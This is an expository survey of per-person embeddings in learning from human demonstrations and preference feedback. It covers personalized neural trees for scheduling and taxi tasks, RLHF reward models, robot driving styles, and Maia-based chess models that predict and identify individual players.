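# Modelling individual differences among human demonstrators: per-person embeddings and whose preferences a system learns

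## What a per-person embedding is, and what goes wrong when people are averaged

A per-person embedding, or person vector, is a short list of numbers that represents one individual inside a machine-learning model. Training sets these numbers from what that person has done or chosen, while the rest of the model is the same for everyone. Researchers have tried person vectors in several kinds of systems that learn from many people: scheduling software that imitates experienced staff, chess programs that predict human moves, robots that learn a task from human teachers, and chatbots trained on people's judgements of their answers.

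The simpler approach in all these fields is to fit a single pooled model to everyone's data, without recording who produced what. This works well where people agree, but where they disagree, the model describes an average person who may not resemble anyone in the data.

### Copying actions, inferring rewards, comparing answers

Learning from demonstrations starts with a record of what a person, the demonstrator, did. The record is a series of pairs, each made up of a situation (a "state") and the action the person took in it. *Interpretable and Personalized Apprenticeship Scheduling* (Paleja, Silva and colleagues, 2019) defines the aim as recovering a policy that predicts what the person would do in a new situation. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains a network to predict the recorded action from the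 situation. It suits skills that are hard to put into words. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup.

Behaviour cloning copies what people do without inferring what they want. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer what they want by looking for a reward function that would explain their recorded behaviour. A reward function scores outcomes or actions by how much the person wants them, and it can guide action in situations that nobody demonstrated. Rawat and Rust's (2026) survey of the field, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describes a Google Maps model that inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

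Many reward functions fit the same behaviour, so the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls the problem of inferring one ill-posed. Rawat and Rust give an extreme case in which the reward of each action is the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. This reward fits the behaviour perfectly, but it generally differs from what the person wants, and predictions based on it can fail as soon as the environment changes.

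People can also state their preferences more directly, by comparing two answers to the same question and picking the better one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these comparisons to train language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the process in three steps. Developers first train a language model that can answer questions. They then collect human comparisons and use them to train a reward model, a network that scores answers to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers earn high scores. RLHF is now one of several stages of training, and in Lambert's account it mostly shapes style and subtler preferences that are hard to quantify.

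The link between scores and choices is usually the Bradley–Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in scores. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Only differences matter, so adding ten points to every answer's score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

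The formula allows for noise, meaning that someone who prefers A will sometimes pick B. Its standard use, however, assumes one function r for everybody. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) object to this assumption in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*. They are concerned with people who want different things, each perhaps quite consistently. With a single r, the formula can only treat these differences as noise.

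### Overtaking on the left and on the right

Paleja and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example in which drivers teach an autonomous car to pass a slower one. Some drivers pass on the left and some on the right. Suppose half the drivers pass on each side, and let −1 mean steering left, 0 going straight and +1 steering right.

A pooled model that outputs a single steering value a, and that training fits by minimising the average squared error, faces the quantity

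½(a + 1)² + ½(a − 1)² = a² + 1.

The average error that training minimises is smallest at a = 0, so the model learns to steer straight into the car ahead. The error there is 1, while either of the two safe manoeuvres has an average error of 2. More data of the same kind does not help, because the mean stays the same. A modest majority does not help either. If 60% of drivers pass on the left, the model steers to −0.2, which still takes it more or less into the back of the other car.

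Machado and Antonelo (2026), in *Diffusion-2BC*, state that squared error leads to the mean of the actions people take in a given situation, which may not be an action anyone demonstrated. They add that a real network may instead settle on one of the habits. A car that always passes on the left is safe, but it ignores the half of its demonstrators who passed on the right. Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Heterogeneous Learning from Demonstration*, describe a similar problem in early work on learning to fly from human pilots. Averaging the trajectories of pilots on the same flight plan gave worse results than using a single trajectory, and other researchers found it more practical to learn from one pilot and ignore the rest.

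One remedy is to have the model output probabilities. It can then assign 50% to left, 50% to right and nothing to the middle, which avoids the collision. Diffusion models, which produce an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, do this for continuous controls such as steering. On a benchmark with several valid actions for the same observation, Machado and Antonelo's diffusion model had an average error 85% lower than plain regression.

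That is enough for many purposes, such as when a car only has to get past and either side will do. But the model still predicts which side a particular driver will choose no better than chance, even if that driver has passed on the left a hundred times, because its output doesn't distinguish between drivers.

The model can instead give each driver a number, ω, and predict steering as ω × g(situation), where g is 1 when there is a slow car to pass and 0 otherwise. Training on the same data with the same squared error gives ω = −1 for the drivers who pass on the left and ω = +1 for the others, and the error falls to zero. The earlier model therefore crashed partly because of squared error and partly because it had no input that distinguished one driver from another. Everybody's data help to fit g, which determines when to pull out, so a new driver has to supply only enough data to fix ω, which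 in this example is a single overtaking manoeuvre.

The same difficulty arises when people compare answers. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) imagine a subjective question on which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer the other. Always giving the majority's answer leaves 49% of users unhappy every time, while choosing each answer in proportion to its support leaves everyone unhappy about half the time. A system that has information about who is asking can do better than either.

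The Bradley–Terry formula makes the loss of information visible. A 51–49 split corresponds to a difference in scores of ln(51/49), or about 0.04. A population in which every single person is nearly indifferent would yield exactly the same difference. From the pooled scores alone nobody could distinguish a bitterly divided public from a bored one. (With many answers in play, pooled scores tend towards the ranking of an old voting rule, the Borda count.)

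### Why a fuller description of the situation does not help

Better state features can sometimes resolve disagreement between drivers. State features are the information the model receives about the situation, such as lane width, traffic speed and weather. If the drivers who passed on the left all had a lorry to their right, the lorry is the missing variable, and adding it resolves the disagreement. Machado and Antonelo note that researchers have similarly dealt with ambiguity at junctions by adding a command such as "turn left" to the input. This works wherever somebody has recorded the command.

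But suppose that two drivers come up behind the same car, on the same road, at the same speed, and one goes left and the other right. No description of the road can separate them, because it is the same description. In symbols, the pooled model estimates

P(action | situation) = Σ P(person | situation) × P(action | situation, person),

where the sum runs over people. One can refine the situation indefinitely. As long as the refinements carry no information about who is driving, and both drivers keep to their habits, the mixture stays at half and half.

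Econometrics has long had a version of this problem. As Rawat and Rust explain, different individuals in the same observed state typically make different choices, which a model where everyone takes the best action cannot account for. Economists usually fix this by adding a variable that the person observes but the analyst does not. A choice the person makes without any doubt then looks random to the analyst. Machine-learning researchers call such variables hidden context.

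In the usual econometric models, the hidden variable is assumed, largely for ease of computation, to take a new, independent value at each decision. But a preference for passing on the left persists from one manoeuvre to the next, so it is worth estimating because past choices help predict future ones. A person vector is in effect a hidden variable that the modeller holds constant across all of one person's decisions.

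In practice, it can be hard to separate the situation from the person. Seat position and the last ten minutes of driving would count as state features in most datasets, but they may well improve predictions by identifying the driver.

### Three ways to obtain the vector

The general form is a function f(situation, person vector) that outputs an action or a score, with the same weights for everyone. The methods differ in where the vector comes from.

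The most direct method treats the vector as a free parameter. Paleja and colleagues start every demonstrator with the same values, then apply gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers to reduce prediction error. Each person's data adjust that person's vector and the parameters shared by everyone. For a new person, the shared parameters stay fixed, while the vector starts at the mean of the existing ones and changes as actions come in. In the toy example that mean is 0, so every newcomer starts as the average driver who goes straight on. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) uses the same method with Maia-2, a network that predicts human players' moves. It freezes the whole network and trains only one new vector for each champion.

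A second network, called an encoder, can compute the vector instead. In the method of Poddar and colleagues, the encoder takes a handful of one person's comparisons and outputs a probability distribution over vectors. The reward model then scores an answer using a vector z from that distribution. Adding a new person takes only a pass through the encoder, with no fitting, and the spread of the distribution indicates how uncertain the guess is. Developers don't need names or demographic details, but they do have to keep each person's comparisons together. A likely weakness is that the encoder learns to infer vectors from the choices of people in the training data, so it may misplace someone who resembles none of them.

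Barreto and colleagues use the vector as a set of weights on shared features. Real features are learned and don't come with names, but suppose they were detail and brevity, and that answer A scores 2 on detail and 0 on brevity while answer B scores the reverse. Someone with weights (1, 0) scores A 2 points higher than B and picks it with a probability of 88%, while someone with weights (0, 1) picks it with a probability of 12%. Averaging their weights gives (½, ½), which scores the two answers equally.

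Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, write the same idea as

r_u(x, y) = e(x, y)ᵀ V w_u.

Here e(x, y) is the list of numbers a frozen network uses to represent the prompt x and the answer y, the columns of V are the shared features, and w_u holds the weights of person u. Each w_u is the sum of a part common to the whole population and a personal deviation. Setting the deviation to zero shows how much of the predictive accuracy depended on it.

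These weights are also fitted parameters, so this approach overlaps with the free-parameter one. In this approach, the weights enter the score linearly, which makes fitting them for a new person a small, well-behaved classification problem. But the model can only represent differences in how much people care about features it already contains.

### What each design costs in data

A pooled model, which ignores who is choosing, has the fewest requirements. Barreto and colleagues show that it is also often better than a personal model when people agree, because the personal model's extra flexibility can raise the number of examples needed without improving the best attainable fit.

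The other extreme is to train a separate model for each person. In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020) took a network that predicts the moves of typical players and tuned a separate copy to each individual, which raised the share of moves predicted correctly by more than 4 percentage points. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the gains appeared only for players with about 5,000 recorded games, or roughly 1,000 hours of play. Fewer than 1% of players on Lichess, a large online chess site, have that many. With 1,000 games, the tuned copy did worse than the network it started from.

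If people are sorted into k groups and each group gets its own model, each model has on average only 1/k of the data. Paleja and Gombolay tried this on recorded games of StarCraft II, a strategy video game, and three group models had a prediction loss 62% higher than that of one pooled network. Adding a person vector to a simple network made almost no difference, but adding it to a network suited to the task, with a memory of the game so far, brought the loss to 12.8% below that of the pooled network. Memory alone lowered the loss by about 1%.

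In chess, the shared design needs far less data from each person. Tang and colleagues used a vector for each player and raised accuracy from 51.4% to 53.2% with 20 games. The gain is modest in absolute terms, but almost anyone can supply 20 games. The shared model in *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale* (2025) used about 1% as much computation per player as separately tuned copies and came within 1% of their accuracy.

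Learning the shared part well requires many raters. In the analysis of Barreto and colleagues, the guaranteed accuracy eventually stops improving if the same raters keep supplying examples, and only adding raters improves it further. For a fixed total number of comparisons, the guarantee is better with many raters who each make a few, though a single comparison gives little data for fitting that rater's vector.

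### What can differ between people

A vector picks up whatever helps to predict a person, and at least four kinds of difference can do that:

- Skill is how well someone does what they are trying to do, as a chess rating measures it.
- Systematic error is a mistake that someone makes again and again in the same direction; McIlroy-Young and colleagues could identify chess players from their mistakes alone.
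- Style is a habitual choice among ways of reaching the same end, such as passing on the left, or playing aggressively where another player of equal strength defends.
- Values are what someone wants to bring about, or how they trade one good thing against another.

A driver who always brakes early may have slow reflexes, misjudge distances, be used to braking early, or care more about passengers' comfort than about arriving on time. The training objective does not distinguish these four explanations, since each fits the same record and could produce the same embedding. But a system meant to help this driver should correct a misjudgement and respect a concern for passengers, so it needs to tell errors from values.

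## Schedulers and taxi drivers: one decision tree with a vector for each person

Given the same list of jobs, one experienced scheduler may start with the nearest deadline while another sends each worker to the closest job. In *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning from Heterogeneous Decision-Making via Personalized Embeddings*, Paleja, Silva and colleagues (2019) built a model that predicts both schedulers' choices, using parameters shared by everyone and a vector for each person. They revised the paper in 2020 as *Interpretable and Personalized Apprenticeship Scheduling*. The model, a Personalized Neural Tree, is a form of behaviour cloning. It is meant to be readable, because the researchers can convert it into an ordinary decision tree after training.

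### A tree with soft branches

An ordinary decision tree works like a flow chart. Each node compares one input with a threshold, such as whether a wait is longer than 30 minutes, and the result determines which branch comes next. Every path ends at a leaf, which names an action. Gradient descent cannot train such a tree directly, because a small change in a threshold usually changes no predictions, so the gradient is usually zero and doesn't show whether to raise or lower the threshold.

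The neural tree replaces each yes or no with a number between 0 and 1. A node computes

y = σ[α (ψ · (β ∘ x − φ))],

where x is the list of inputs, β and φ hold a weight and a threshold for each input, ∘ multiplies the lists entry by entry, and σ is the logistic function. The list ψ has a 1 for one input and a 0 for all the others, so each node reads a single input. The number α sets how sharp the branch is. Suppose a node with weight 1 compares a wait of 40 minutes with a threshold of 30. With α = 0.1 it outputs 0.73, and 73% of the probability goes down the "yes" branch. With α = 1 practically all of it does. Multiplying these numbers along a path gives the probability of reaching a leaf, and the tree's prediction is the average of the leaves' action probabilities, weighted accordingly.

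The person vector ω is part of x, so any node can test one of its numbers, just as it can test a deadline or a distance. One node might split people by the first number in their vector, and the two branches could then have different thresholds for waiting. But each node tests only one input, so no single node can compare the wait with a personal limit, and the tree needs separate branches for separate limits.

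Training minimises the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the tree assigned to the action the person took. The loss is 0.69 when that probability is 50% and 0.05 when it is 95%.

For scheduling, Paleja and colleagues also break each choice into comparisons. If someone picks one of 20 jobs, the tree receives the differences between that job and each of the 19 others, such as an earlier deadline or a longer walk, and learns to predict which job in each pair the person prefers. They use each pair in both orders, so a single choice yields 38 training examples.

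### Keeping the vector tied to behaviour

Minimizing cross-entropy does not force the tree to use each person's vector, ω. Much of what schedulers do is the same for everyone, since nobody can put two workers in the same spot at once, and the tree can predict those shared decisions without ω. If it never uses ω, the vectors are arbitrary numbers. The same failure can occur in later methods that compute the vectors with an encoder.

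Paleja and colleagues therefore add a term that rewards mutual information between the vector ω and the behaviour τ:

I(ω; τ) = H(ω) − H(ω | τ).

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so the formula gives how much watching someone reduces the uncertainty about their vector. Suppose half the demonstrators follow one rule and half another, with a different vector for each rule. The mutual information is 1 bit if behaviour always reveals the rule, and 0 if the tree predicts the same actions whatever the vector.

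Computing the mutual information exactly would require the probability of every possible vector given the behaviour. Instead, a second network, q, predicts the vector from a situation and an action. The average of log q(ω | situation, action), plus H(ω), is a lower bound on the mutual information, and training raises this bound. If q is a bell curve of fixed width centred on the predicted vector, raising the bound amounts to minimising the squared distance between the predicted and actual vectors.

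Simplifying to the squared error drops H(ω), the term that rewards variety among the vectors. If everyone had the same vector, q could predict it perfectly and the error would be zero, but so would the mutual information. The cross-entropy still has to make the vectors differ from person to person.

### From the average person to a particular one

A new person's vector starts at the training mean. The tree predicts each of their actions before it happens, and after each action one gradient step moves the vector towards values that would have made that action more probable. The researchers freeze the shared parameters partly to avoid overfitting to a few actions, and partly because q would need retraining whenever the tree changed.

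Predictions are least reliable in the first few steps. Paleja and Gombolay (2019), in *Inferring Personalized Bayesian Embeddings for Learning from Heterogeneous Demonstration*, tested a forerunner of the tree, a Bayesian neural network that also took a person vector as input. They found that a plain network that ignored who was acting could do better early in an episode. They therefore used the plain network until the vector had nearly stopped changing, then switched to the Bayesian one. On mock schedulers who each followed one of three hidden rules, this combination beat all the alternatives once it had more than three schedules to learn from. Comparing chosen jobs with rejected ones helped more, raising the Bayesian network's accuracy about fourfold.

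### Turning it back into an ordinary tree

To obtain a readable tree, Paleja and colleagues keep the one input each node uses, push α towards infinity so that every output becomes 0 or 1, and keep only the most probable action at each leaf. The converted tree still needs a vector for each person as input, and the unconverted tree has to supply that vector from a sample of the person's actions.

Conversion also loses some of the advantage of a continuous vector. A hard threshold on ω sorts people into two groups, and two people on the same side of every threshold get the same predictions. The tree's size therefore limits how many types of people it can distinguish.

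In a user study, twenty university students computed predictions by hand from a converted tree and from a neural network. They were faster and more accurate with the tree, and they rated it easier to interpret. An anonymous reviewer of the paper by Paleja and colleagues found this unsurprising, since a tree needs far fewer calculations and nobody computes a network by hand in practice. The reviewer was more interested in whether people can spot and repair a faulty tree more easily than a faulty network.

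### Two hidden rules

The simplest test is a toy task in which the right answer depends on who is acting. Each observation consists of x, which is 0 or 1, and z, which comes from a bell curve centred on zero. Every demonstrator follows one of two hidden rules, λ = 1 or λ = 2, and gives the label

y = x if (z > 0 and λ = 1) or (z < 0 and λ = 2), and y = 0 otherwise.

Everybody agrees when x is 0. When x is 1, followers of the two rules always disagree.

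A model that does not know the rule can get every case with x = 0 right. With x = 1 it can do no better than chance, whatever z is, provided that both rules are equally common. Its accuracy is therefore at most

P(x = 0) × 1 + P(x = 1) × ½ = 1 − P(x = 1)/2.

Paleja and colleagues do not state how often x is 1, even in their supplement. If x were 1 half the time, a model that didn't know the rule could get at most 75% right, which it could do by always answering 0. But the baselines all score between 54% and 56%, which is the most such a model could get if x is 1 about 90% of the time. This fits the paper's remark that guessing gets about 50% right when the two labels are nearly equally common. If so, the baselines have probably learned all they can without knowing the rule.

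The Personalized Neural Tree scores 97.3% in the results table but 95.3% in the text. Both figures are above the ceiling unless x is almost always 0, so the vector must carry information about the rule.

The best possible accuracy for a learner of this kind is 97.5%, and the tree nearly reaches it. Each sequence has 20 observations, and the vector starts at the mean, which carries no information about the rule. The first time x is 1, even a perfect learner is therefore wrong half the time. That observation identifies the rule, so the learner makes no more mistakes and averages half a mistake in 20 predictions, an error rate of 2.5%.

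It reaches that result only because it receives the true label after each prediction. A pooled network that predicts from x and z alone cannot use those labels, but a model with a memory of the sequence could in principle solve the task without a person vector.

### Clusters and codes

Two older ways of handling differences between people failed on the toy task, even though it has only two types of demonstrator. One is the method of Nikolaidis and colleagues (2015). As Paleja and Gombolay describe it, an algorithm sorts the data into clusters of similar points, and a separate model learns from each cluster, so each has only part of the data. The method also assigns a newcomer to a single group, even if the person is a mixture of several, and ignores differences within a group.

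Clustering scored 54.2% in the toy task, probably because followers of the two rules see the same range of x and z and give the label 1 equally often. They differ only in how the label relates to z. The clustering comes before any prediction, so prediction errors cannot correct it when it groups people by the wrong difference.

The other method, InfoGAIL (Li, Song and Ermon, 2017), learns its groups during training. It gives each recorded sequence of actions a code, such as 1, 2 or 3, and trains a policy to imitate people so closely that a second network cannot distinguish the policy's actions from theirs. A mutual-information term ties the code to behaviour, much as in the Personalized Neural Tree. Each code belongs to a sequence, so two sequences from the same driver can get different codes. A style that falls between two groups has no code of its own.

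InfoGAIL normally needs a simulator in which the policy can try out actions. Paleja and colleagues tested it without one, reasoning that many real settings don't have one. Its low scores in their comparison are therefore weak evidence against discrete codes in general.

### What the scheduling and taxi results rest on

In the scheduling task, two agents have to complete 20 jobs with deadlines, waiting periods and travel times. Each simulated demonstrator picks the job with the highest score on a formula that combines urgency, closeness and position in the list. The formula's weights are random and differ between demonstrators.

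In the taxi task, a driver wants to pick up a passenger in either the city or a village. The city always has a passenger, but traffic on the way can delay the driver by up to an hour. The road to the village is clear, but the wait for a passenger there can also last up to an hour, and the driver learns how long it will be only on arrival.

The table gives the percentage of actions that each model predicted correctly.

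| Model | Toy task | Scheduling | Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled network | 55.4 | 5.0 | 76.2 |
| One network per cluster | 54.2 | 5.0 | 76.2 |
| InfoGAIL without a simulator | 54.7 | 25.7 | 75.5 |
| Soft tree without vectors | 55.3 | 52.4 | 76.7 |
| Ordinary decision tree | 55.8 | 32.4 | 74.9 |
| Ordinary tree with the learned vectors as inputs | 53.7 | 32.9 | 87.9 |
| Personalized Neural Tree | 97.3 | 96.1 | 88.2 |
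| Personalized Neural Tree after conversion | 96.1 | 99.7 | 77.7 |

The pooled network scored 5.0% on scheduling, the same as naming one job every time, since each of the 20 jobs comes up once. It apparently failed to learn even the constraints that all the schedulers obey, so this comparison exaggerates the harm done by pooling. The soft tree without vectors is a fairer baseline. Vectors probably explain most of the gap between its 52.4% and the method's 96.1%, though the pairwise comparisons may explain some of it, as they raised an ordinary tree from 32.4% to 45.5%. The method also needs little data, since going from 15 schedules to 150 improved its accuracy by only about 2%.

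Surprisingly, converting the tree to a simpler one raised the scheduling score to 99.7%. A reviewer of Paleja and colleagues' paper suggested that the simpler tree overfits less. The converted tree may also score higher because it starts with a vector already inferred using the unconverted tree, and so avoids early predictions made before the vector is known. If that vector was inferred from the same actions the converted tree then had to predict, the score would overstate its accuracy.

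On the taxi task, the tree beats the baselines by about 12 percentage points. The 2019 version, trained without the mutual-information term, had a reported accuracy of 89.0%, so the accuracy does not seem to come from that term. The cleanest evidence that the vectors help comes from the ordinary decision tree, whose accuracy rose from 74.9% to 87.9% when the learned vectors were added to its inputs.

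The same addition did not help the ordinary tree on the toy task, probably because ordinary tree algorithms choose one split at a time, and splitting on either the rule or the sign of z is no use there until the tree has also split on the other.

Conversion removes most of the gain on the taxi task. The converted tree scores 77.7%, only one point higher than the soft tree without vectors. Training an ordinary tree on the vectors would be a better way to get a model that is both readable and personalized.

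Paleja and colleagues generated their taxi data, which they call "real-world", by running participants' strategies, written as decision trees, on a computer rather than by recording drivers. They collected 98 trees, discarded 28 that did not produce successful trips, and used the other 70. They then tested each model on new trips from the same 70 strategies. The differences between strategies come from people, but the behaviour is much more consistent than a driver's, because a written tree gives the same answer in the same situation every time, whereas a driver may get impatient or misread the traffic. Discarding the failed trees also removed some of the differences in skill.

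It is also unclear what the taxi vectors represent. Someone who avoids the city may hate traffic or underestimate the wait in the village. One reviewer of Paleja and colleagues' paper asked for examples of how the policy differs between demonstrators, but the converted trees in the supplement come only from synthetic tasks.

One smaller experiment did record people's own movements. Ten people guided a robot arm through four table-tennis strokes, and the models predicted the main direction of movement at each moment. The Personalized Neural Tree was right 59.6% of the time, compared with 36.7% for InfoGAIL and 18.1% for the pooled network. There were 40 demonstrations, about one per person for each stroke, so the vector may have captured differences between strokes more than differences between players.

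The need for true actions at test time also limits where the method is useful. It suits an assistant that suggests the next job to a scheduler, who then accepts or overrules the suggestion. The vector stops improving if the scheduler stops responding. Paleja and colleagues warn that the model will not represent kinds of people who are missing from the training data, and that a vector could reveal traits that reflect badly on someone.

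### Robotics since then

Much of robotics still treats its demonstrators as one person. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) defines the field as learning from one or more proficient agents, who together count as "the expert". In *Imitation from Heterogeneous Demonstrations using Grounded Latent-Action World Models* (2026), Wang, Lei and colleagues use "heterogeneous demonstrations" to mean data from different robots and simulators rather than from different people. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) does deal with differences between demonstrators, but these are in expertise, and the aim is to learn well despite the weaker demonstrators.

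Clusters are still used where varied behaviour is enough and nobody needs to predict an individual. *Making the World React Realistically* (2026) describes simulated traffic for testing autonomous cars, in which an encoder assigns each vehicle to one of three driving styles based on its recent motion.

*Drive My Way* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) models individual drivers and has the kind of recordings that the taxi study lacked. Thirty people drove through 20 scenarios in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. An encoder computes each driver's vector from a questionnaire about their background and driving habits. Training moves this vector closer to a summary of the same person's driving and further from summaries of other people's. A new driver could therefore get a vector without driving, but the link between questionnaire answers and driving style was learned from only thirty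 people.

In user studies, the car's behaviour was recognisable as each driver's own style, but this does not show that the car drives as they would. Training pairs each driver with the least similar one and encourages the policy to treat the two differently, which may exaggerate their styles.

*PECAN* (Nemlekar, Ramirez Sanchez and Losey, 2024) lets people choose a style directly. One encoder extracts the task, such as handing over a plate or pouring coffee, from a demonstration, and another extracts the style as a point on a line or in a square. A decoder turns any combination of task and style into a movement. People label only the most extreme demonstrations, such as those where a robot arm passes closest to them or stays farthest away. Training places these extremes at opposite ends of the line, and intermediate styles then tend to fall in order between them. A given position on a slider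 should therefore produce roughly the same distance between arm and person in every task.

Fourteen people tried this with a real robot arm. When they had to set the style for pouring coffee without a preview, they needed fewer attempts with PECAN than with an earlier method whose slider was less consistent across tasks, and 11 of the 14 preferred PECAN. In a second study, on simulated driving, Nemlekar and colleagues compared PECAN with a system that infers a person's style from which of two trajectories they prefer. Participants tended to prefer choosing the style directly, especially once they were used to doing so.

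People can adjust a slider as soon as they change their minds, whereas a vector inferred from past behaviour can't be updated until there is new behaviour to learn from. But a slider offers only the range of styles that the training demonstrations cover. In the robot-arm study, the researchers assigned the target distances at random, so they measured how easily people could find a given style but not whether anyone would have chosen it.

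## Chess players: predicting one person's moves

In chess, both players see the whole board and nearly everyone is trying to win, so two people who choose different moves in the same position rarely want different things. A chess player's vector therefore captures skill, habitual mistakes and style, and its success at predicting moves is not evidence that a vector could capture a difference in goals. Chess is still useful for studying person vectors because websites such as Lichess publish billions of games with every move recorded.

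Some people, however, play for a draw or try out an opening without caring much about the result. The board also isn't quite the whole situation, since people play differently when they are short of time.

The standard measure is move-matching accuracy, the share of positions from real games in which the model predicts the person's move. *Chessformer* (2026), which introduced the Maia-3 model, calculates this accuracy without the first ten moves of each game, which players can memorise, or any moves after a player's clock first drops below 30 seconds.

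### From rating bands to single players

Maia-3 belongs to a family of models that predict the moves people will play rather than the moves they should play. The first version, from 2020, had nine networks, each trained on players near one rating between 1100 and 1900. A rating summarises a player's results, and on Lichess someone rated 200 points above their opponent should win about 75% of the time. Each network was in effect a pooled model of people of similar strength.

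McIlroy-Young and colleagues improved Maia's predictions by tuning a copy to each of 400 players, though they had expected the differences between individuals to be too small to help much. For players with 5,000 games, the copies predicted 55.0% of moves, compared with 53.2% for the Maia model nearest their rating. For players with 40,000 games, the figures were 58.0% and 52.8%. Memorised openings explain only part of the gain, because it persisted late in the game, when almost every position was new.

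The researchers also used the copies to identify players. They ran all 400 copies on 100 games by an unknown player and picked the copy that predicted the most moves. That copy belonged to the right player 98% of the time.

A small advantage in prediction is enough to identify the player because it adds up over many moves. Suppose the right copy predicts 55% of a player's moves and each of the others predicts 50%. In one game of 40 moves, the right copy leads by two correct predictions on average. Luck can easily reverse that lead, which typically varies by four or five. Over 100 games, the average lead grows to 200, while the typical variation grows only to about 45.

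McIlroy-Young and colleagues also derive a bound. To identify one of n players with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to have

m > (24/ε²) × [ln n + ln(1/δ)]

moves, where ε is the right copy's relative advantage (0.1 in the example). The bound is loose, as it asks for about 20,000 moves to reach 90% certainty here. But it grows only with the logarithm of n. Going from 400 candidates to 40,000 raises the requirement by little more than half.

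*Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style* (McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues, 2022) trained an encoder to identify players. The encoder turns each game into a vector of 512 numbers, and training moves the vectors of the same person's games closer together and those of different people's games further apart. A player's vector is the average of their game vectors. The encoder cannot predict moves, but it adapts easily to new players. Given 100 of a player's games with the first 15 moves removed, it picked the right player out of 2,844 candidates 86% of the time, even for players it had not trained on.

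Accuracy rose to 98% when the opening moves were included. A simple tally of each player's opening moves reached 93%, so much of what distinguishes players is the set of openings they have learned. The researchers also divided individual players' games as White by whether they began with the king's pawn or the queen's pawn, and the two sets were on average as far apart as the games of two different people. The encoder still identified 93% of players when all the candidates had ratings close to 1900, so skill alone does not explain the results.

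### Turning rating vectors into player vectors

Maia-2 replaced the nine networks with a single network and 11 vectors of 128 numbers each, one for every rating band from below 1100 to above 2000. Everyone in a band shares a vector. Maia4All, a 2025 method by Tang and colleagues, gives individual players their own vectors of the same kind.

Starting with the vector for a player's rating band and adjusting it to their games barely works when the rest of Maia-2 is frozen. Maia-2 was trained to distinguish only 11 vectors, so it probably responds too weakly to the small differences between the vectors of two equally strong players.

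Tang and colleagues therefore begin with an enrichment stage. They choose the 100 most active players in each band as "prototypes" and give each a vector that starts as a copy of the band's. They then train these 1,100 vectors and the shared network together, using up to about 2,500 games per player, so the network now has to distinguish individual players. Active players provide enough data to learn their vectors well, and taking equal numbers from each band keeps the network from specialising in one level. Accuracy on new players fell when the researchers took prototypes from only one group, whether weak, middling or strong players.

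The second stage adds a new player. A matching network, trained to recognise which prototype produced a set of moves, takes the newcomer's games as input and gives each prototype a probability. The newcomer's vector starts as a weighted average of the most similar prototypes' vectors. Gradient descent then adjusts it to fit the newcomer's moves while the shared network stays frozen. Matching comes first because choosing among known players is easier than predicting moves, so a few games are enough to give a rough idea of how the newcomer plays.

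The table shows the percentage of moves predicted correctly for new players, by the number of games available from each.

| Model | 20 games | 50 games | 200 games | 500 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia-2, rating only | 51.5 | 51.5 | 51.5 | 51.5 |
| Personal vector without enrichment | 51.9 | 51.9 | 52.0 | 52.0 |
| Enriched, vector started from rating | 52.5 | 52.8 | 53.0 | 53.1 |
| Enriched, vector started from similar players | 53.2 | 53.3 | 53.5 | 53.7 |

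Without enrichment, 500 games improve predictions hardly more than 20 do. With enrichment, 20 games and a good starting vector give better predictions than 500 games and a starting vector based on the player's rating, so most of the benefit comes from what the system has learned about other players. With 20 games, the system predicts 51.7% of moves from the starting vector alone, about the same as Maia-2, and adjusting the vector adds another 1.5 percentage points.

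With 500 games, tuning the shared network as well as the new player's vector gave 54.0%, slightly better than tuning the vector alone. With 20 games it gave 53.0%, slightly worse than tuning the vector alone, presumably because the network overfitted.

The test may slightly overstate how well the method works. The "new" players had long histories, but Tang and colleagues kept only their first few games for training. Someone who really has played only 20 games may still be changing their openings every week.

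### How much is left once the rating is known

How much a person vector appears to help depends on what information the model already had. In *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale*, vectors for 47,864 players raised accuracy from 54.4% to 59.0%, a far larger gain than Maia4All's. But the base model received only the board, so part of the improvement must come from learning each player's strength, which Maia-2 already gets from the rating.

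Averaging the vectors in that study gave sensible results. A vector trained on two players' merged games was close to the average of the players' individual vectors. In one example, the averaged player's moves also fell between the two players' moves on measures such as danger to the king.

*Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) tries to separate style from strength. It builds on a frozen Maia-3, which takes both players' ratings as input. A second network adjusts the probabilities of Maia-3's 16 most likely moves, using a vector of 32 numbers for each player and a chess engine's evaluations where available. Since Maia-3 already accounts for rating, the vector should mostly capture what the rating leaves out.

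Knowing who was playing improved predictions only slightly. Among players rated above 2500, it reduced the cross-entropy by 0.41% and left accuracy at 62.8%. The reduction in cross-entropy was larger for weaker players, reaching 1.4% for those rated 1000 to 1250, perhaps because they consider a wider range of moves. The gain was concentrated in the opening and vanished when players had less than ten seconds left. For nearly four in ten of the players rated above 2500, the personal vector did not improve on a generic one.

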